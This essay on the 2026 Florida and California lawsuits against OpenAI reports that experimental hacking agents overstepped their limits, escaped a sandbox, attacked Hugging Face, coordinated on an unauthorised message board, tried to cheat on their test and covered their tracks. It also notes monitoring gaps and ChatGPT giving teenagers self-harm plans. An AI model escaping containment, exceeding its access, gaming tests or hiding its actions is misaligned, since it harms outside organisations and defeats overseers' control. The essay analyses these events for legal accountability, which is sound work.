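Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, partly over assurances that ChatGPT was safe. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public about how carefully it tests its models. Neither suit rests on a signed certificate, so both states must rely on statements the company published for other reasons, such as reassuring customers.

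### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models ran as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, inside a sandbox meant to keep them away from real systems. They reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and around 700 had joined the attack, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026). Slabe writes that the agents also hacked at least one other company and were trying to cheat on the test and cover their tracks.

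Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on repairs instead of suing.

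California's case depends more on what OpenAI noticed than on the damage. The company says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state alleges that for weeks beforehand OpenAI had "ignored or missed" signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

### What California calls misleading

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two companies, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It also lists "Does 1-100", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later, but names no executive.

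The complaint's opening summary alleges that OpenAI gave several assurances and broke its own policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

| What OpenAI allegedly claimed or implied | Kind | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight | Mostly process | Monitoring logs, and records of when staff looked at them |
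| It monitored its models robustly | Process, apart from "robustly" | The share of activity the monitors covered, and the incidents they missed |
| Its sandboxes were secure enough to stop models breaking out | Substance, about the test environment | Network settings, earlier security tests and the escape itself |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | Substance | Expert opinion about which safeguards were appropriate |
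| It followed its internal policies | Process | The policies, and records of what staff did |

"Constant oversight" is the easiest of these to check. If the logs show that agents reached the internet on a Thursday evening and nobody looked until Monday, oversight wasn't constant, unless OpenAI can argue that an automated monitor counts. OpenAI had disclosed in its February safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex that it didn't monitor internal use in real time. California could use that disclosure to argue that OpenAI knew it shouldn't promise constant oversight, and OpenAI could respond that it had told the public the truth.

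The claim about sandboxes is substantive, but it's much easier to disprove than specimen B because it concerns one definite event. If OpenAI said its sandboxes would prevent a model from breaking out, a single escape proved it wrong, but if it said only that it had designed them to, the July attack doesn't show whether the statement was true. The summary mostly paraphrases OpenAI's assurances, so whether the attack disproves them will depend largely on the original wording.

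Opposing experts would probably dispute what counts as "appropriate safeguards." California can avoid part of that dispute because it alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections while training and experimenting with its models. If OpenAI had told the public that its safeguards applied throughout development, records of the missing protections could show that this was misleading without anyone deciding which safeguards were appropriate. OpenAI would probably answer that researchers have to remove some protections to find out what a model can do, and that the sandbox was itself a safeguard.

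The allegation about internal policies does not establish deception on its own, because breaking an internal policy deceives the public only if the company had led people to believe it was following that policy. Otherwise the breach is evidence of carelessness, which may still help the state.

Xinhua also reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Records could resolve this discrepancy, which would be damaging if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list, but less so if it had called them examples or found the others later.

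California still has to get OpenAI's records. It accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools for obtaining documents, and those documents matter most for its allegations about process.

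### The legal grounds and OpenAI's answer

The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. California courts treat a practice as fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew a statement was false. The prosecutions of Richard Scrushy and Mark Forkner failed because they had to prove that kind of knowledge.

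A public nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement. It covers interference with rights that a community shares, and California argues that OpenAI's tests endangered any computer connected to the internet. OpenAI could reply that an attack on a few organisations doesn't interfere with the public's rights.

The complaint's caption doesn't cite SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. SB 53's rule against misleading statements is also a poor fit, because it concerns catastrophic risk and excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has neither limit. It also lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice, so the state could still use SB 53 if it found a breach.

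OpenAI may also have made promises directly to Bonta. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a binding agreement from 2025, when Bonta cleared the company's restructuring. The agreement reportedly required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If so, the committee's minutes could show whether it reviewed the experimental models.

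California wants restitution, the surrender of profits, and court orders to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. Counting one for each of 80 incidents would bring the penalty to $200,000 per defendant, while counting one for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading assurance would bring it to $2.5 billion.

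*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says that after the attack it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI added that the suit appears to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

This argument has some merit, since Slabe notes that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar incidents. But it is a better defense against the charge of unusual carelessness than against the charge of deception. If every laboratory has trouble containing its agents, each has a reason not to assure the public that its own are under strict control.

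The case is at an early stage. On 22 November Bonta was still introducing it to the public in a newsletter, accusing OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

Florida's suit is mainly about harm to ChatGPT users, especially children, and to the victims of users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an OpenAI LinkedIn post, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and a web page that calls safety "core to our mission". The state also alleges that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing.

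A court might well dismiss "core to our mission" as puffery. The sentence about teenagers is more definite, and anyone with a ChatGPT account could test it. The complaint cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate who posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, restricted diets or self-injury.

Even so, the word "helps" makes the statement easier for OpenAI to defend. Seat belts help keep passengers safe, though some passengers who wear them still die. The research also dates from August 2025, before OpenAI introduced some parental controls that September, so the company could argue that the researchers tested an older product. Florida says those controls work only if parents choose to link their accounts, which a court can easily check in the product's settings.

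To win its deception claim, Florida must show a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, but "wilful" includes cases where the defendant should have known the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so an executive who sincerely believed that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers could still lose.

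Nine of the ten counts name Altman. Four are under Florida's consumer protection law and cover unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and the collection of children's data. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Most of these don't depend on a false statement. Negligence, for instance, requires proof that the defendants failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm.

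Florida also has to connect Altman personally to the conduct. It alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies, chose which features went into production, and overruled staff who wanted more time to test the GPT-4o model. OpenAI allegedly spent one week on tests that needed months, so it could launch a day before Google released a competing model. Emails and launch approvals could show how long the tests took and who cut them short, but experts would have to judge whether a week was adequate.

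One allegation concerns a process statement. According to the complaint, Altman assured board members in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, but when the board asked for proof, it learned that the panel hadn't approved some of them. If that is right, the directors were able to check the claim just by asking for the paperwork.

Florida draws many of its allegations about Altman from press reports, including a New Yorker article based on interviews with more than a hundred people. The state would need witnesses or documents to prove these allegations at trial. Altman has described himself as "an honest and trustworthy business person".

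The remaining count, fraudulent misrepresentation, names only OpenAI. Florida doesn't explain why it left Altman out, but the assurance it relies on came from the company's account, not his. Florida alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT wasn't safe for teenagers. Fraud normally requires more than carelessness about the truth, so showing only that OpenAI should have known probably isn't enough.

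OpenAI has previewed one defence in three private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360 reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company argues chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. If Florida's courts agreed, the two product-liability counts would be at risk, but the deception count wouldn't be, since a company can also mislead people about a service. In April, the state opened a separate criminal investigation over the shooting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI has denied responsibility and said it is cooperating.

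The civil case spent part of the summer in federal court, until a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Attorney General James Uthmeier told OpenAI in a video, "Stop calling it safe." *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and from developing new models without independent guardrails, and would keep minors off ChatGPT. Florida's motion cites the Hugging Face break-in as part of its evidence. A law requiring specimen B would make executives sign a statement very close to the one Florida wants OpenAI to stop making.

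### What a signed certificate would have added

Neither specimen would have covered the break-in. Specimen A concerns evaluations of the released model, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation of models it hadn't released. Altman could have signed specimen A truthfully about OpenAI's public models the following week. Specimen B has a similar gap if "this model" means the version that customers get, with its safeguards in place. A useful certificate would have needed a separate clause about testing:

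> "From 1 April to 30 June 2026, we ran every hacking evaluation in an environment with no route to the internet. I have read the network test of 28 March and the list of unresolved alerts."

With such a certificate, California could start by questioning the person who signed it. As it is, the state would have to work out who knew what, because many employees at the two companies it is suing may have drafted and approved the assurances.

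The certificate also covers a three-month period, so an investigator would know which logs to request. A web page can stay online for years while the company's practices change, and the two sides can then argue about which period it described.

The record of what the signer had read would help most with California's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. Ignoring a warning is very different from missing it, although the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require the state to choose between them. The signer could hardly claim to have missed alerts about agents misusing outside computers if the list of alerts had included them. If somebody had left them off, investigators would want to know who compiled the list.

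Asking for the network test might even have prevented the attack by leading engineers to the weakness. But these agents were good at hacking and could have found a route that a competent test had missed. The certificate would then have been false even though the signer had been careful, and a good-faith exception should protect such a signer.

A certificate would help the states' present claims but is not essential to them. The SEC obtained penalties from Boeing and its chief executive over an ordinary press release, and California could similarly compare OpenAI's assurances with the company's internal records. A certificate would help most in a case against an individual. It would also give Florida a safety statement from Altman himself for its fraud count, which now cites a LinkedIn post by the company.

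### A crime that needs no false statement

Slabe instead proposes making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent its AI from causing serious harm. A person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed several offences. But an AI isn't a legal person, and Slabe argues that no existing offence clearly applies to the company either. American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, so prosecutors still need a human with a guilty mind.

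Under the proposal, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by law, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. It would not have to prove that the AI or any employee intended the harm. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence could apply to tests like OpenAI's. The defendant would avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

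The model is a British offence from 2023. A large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe finds American precedents in two Supreme Court cases, from 1943 and 1975, which upheld convictions of senior officers for violations by their staff. Officers could be convicted even if they hadn't known about the violations, but could defend themselves by showing they had been powerless to prevent them.

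The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat a company's AI much like an employee, so that its conduct counted as the company's own. Slabe objects that this ignores how careful the company was, and that courts would have to infer a guilty mind from patterns of harmful behaviour, which are expensive to investigate. Gabriel Weil, also a legal scholar, would make developers pay for damage however careful they had been. Slabe is sympathetic to this as a rule for compensation, but thinks a criminal conviction should express blame, which a company that took every reasonable precaution doesn't deserve. Convicting careful developers might also deter useful work.

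The defence would require a jury to decide which precautions were reasonable, which is about as open to dispute as specimen B. Slabe writes that a responsible laboratory "would have little to worry about", which seems too optimistic while nobody has agreed what a responsible laboratory does. The proposal puts the burden of proof on the company, which is sensible because the company has the records. But a jury left in doubt would then have to convict, whereas doubt in a criminal trial normally favours the defendant.

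The offence also applies only after harm has occurred. Five datasets might well fall below the threshold, in which case OpenAI would have faced no charge over the July attack. Slabe expects few convictions. The aim is for the threat of prosecution to change how companies behave before anything goes wrong, as it would have to do to prevent a catastrophe.

A narrower problem is that the defendant must have both developed and deployed the system. If one company builds a model and another runs it carelessly, the wording might cover neither. A legislature could fix that by applying the offence to either company and judging each on the precautions it could have taken.

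One clear advantage of the proposal over rules about false statements is that a company could not protect itself by staying silent. The company would need dated records of its precautions to defend itself, and a signed process attestation would be useful evidence if those records supported it.
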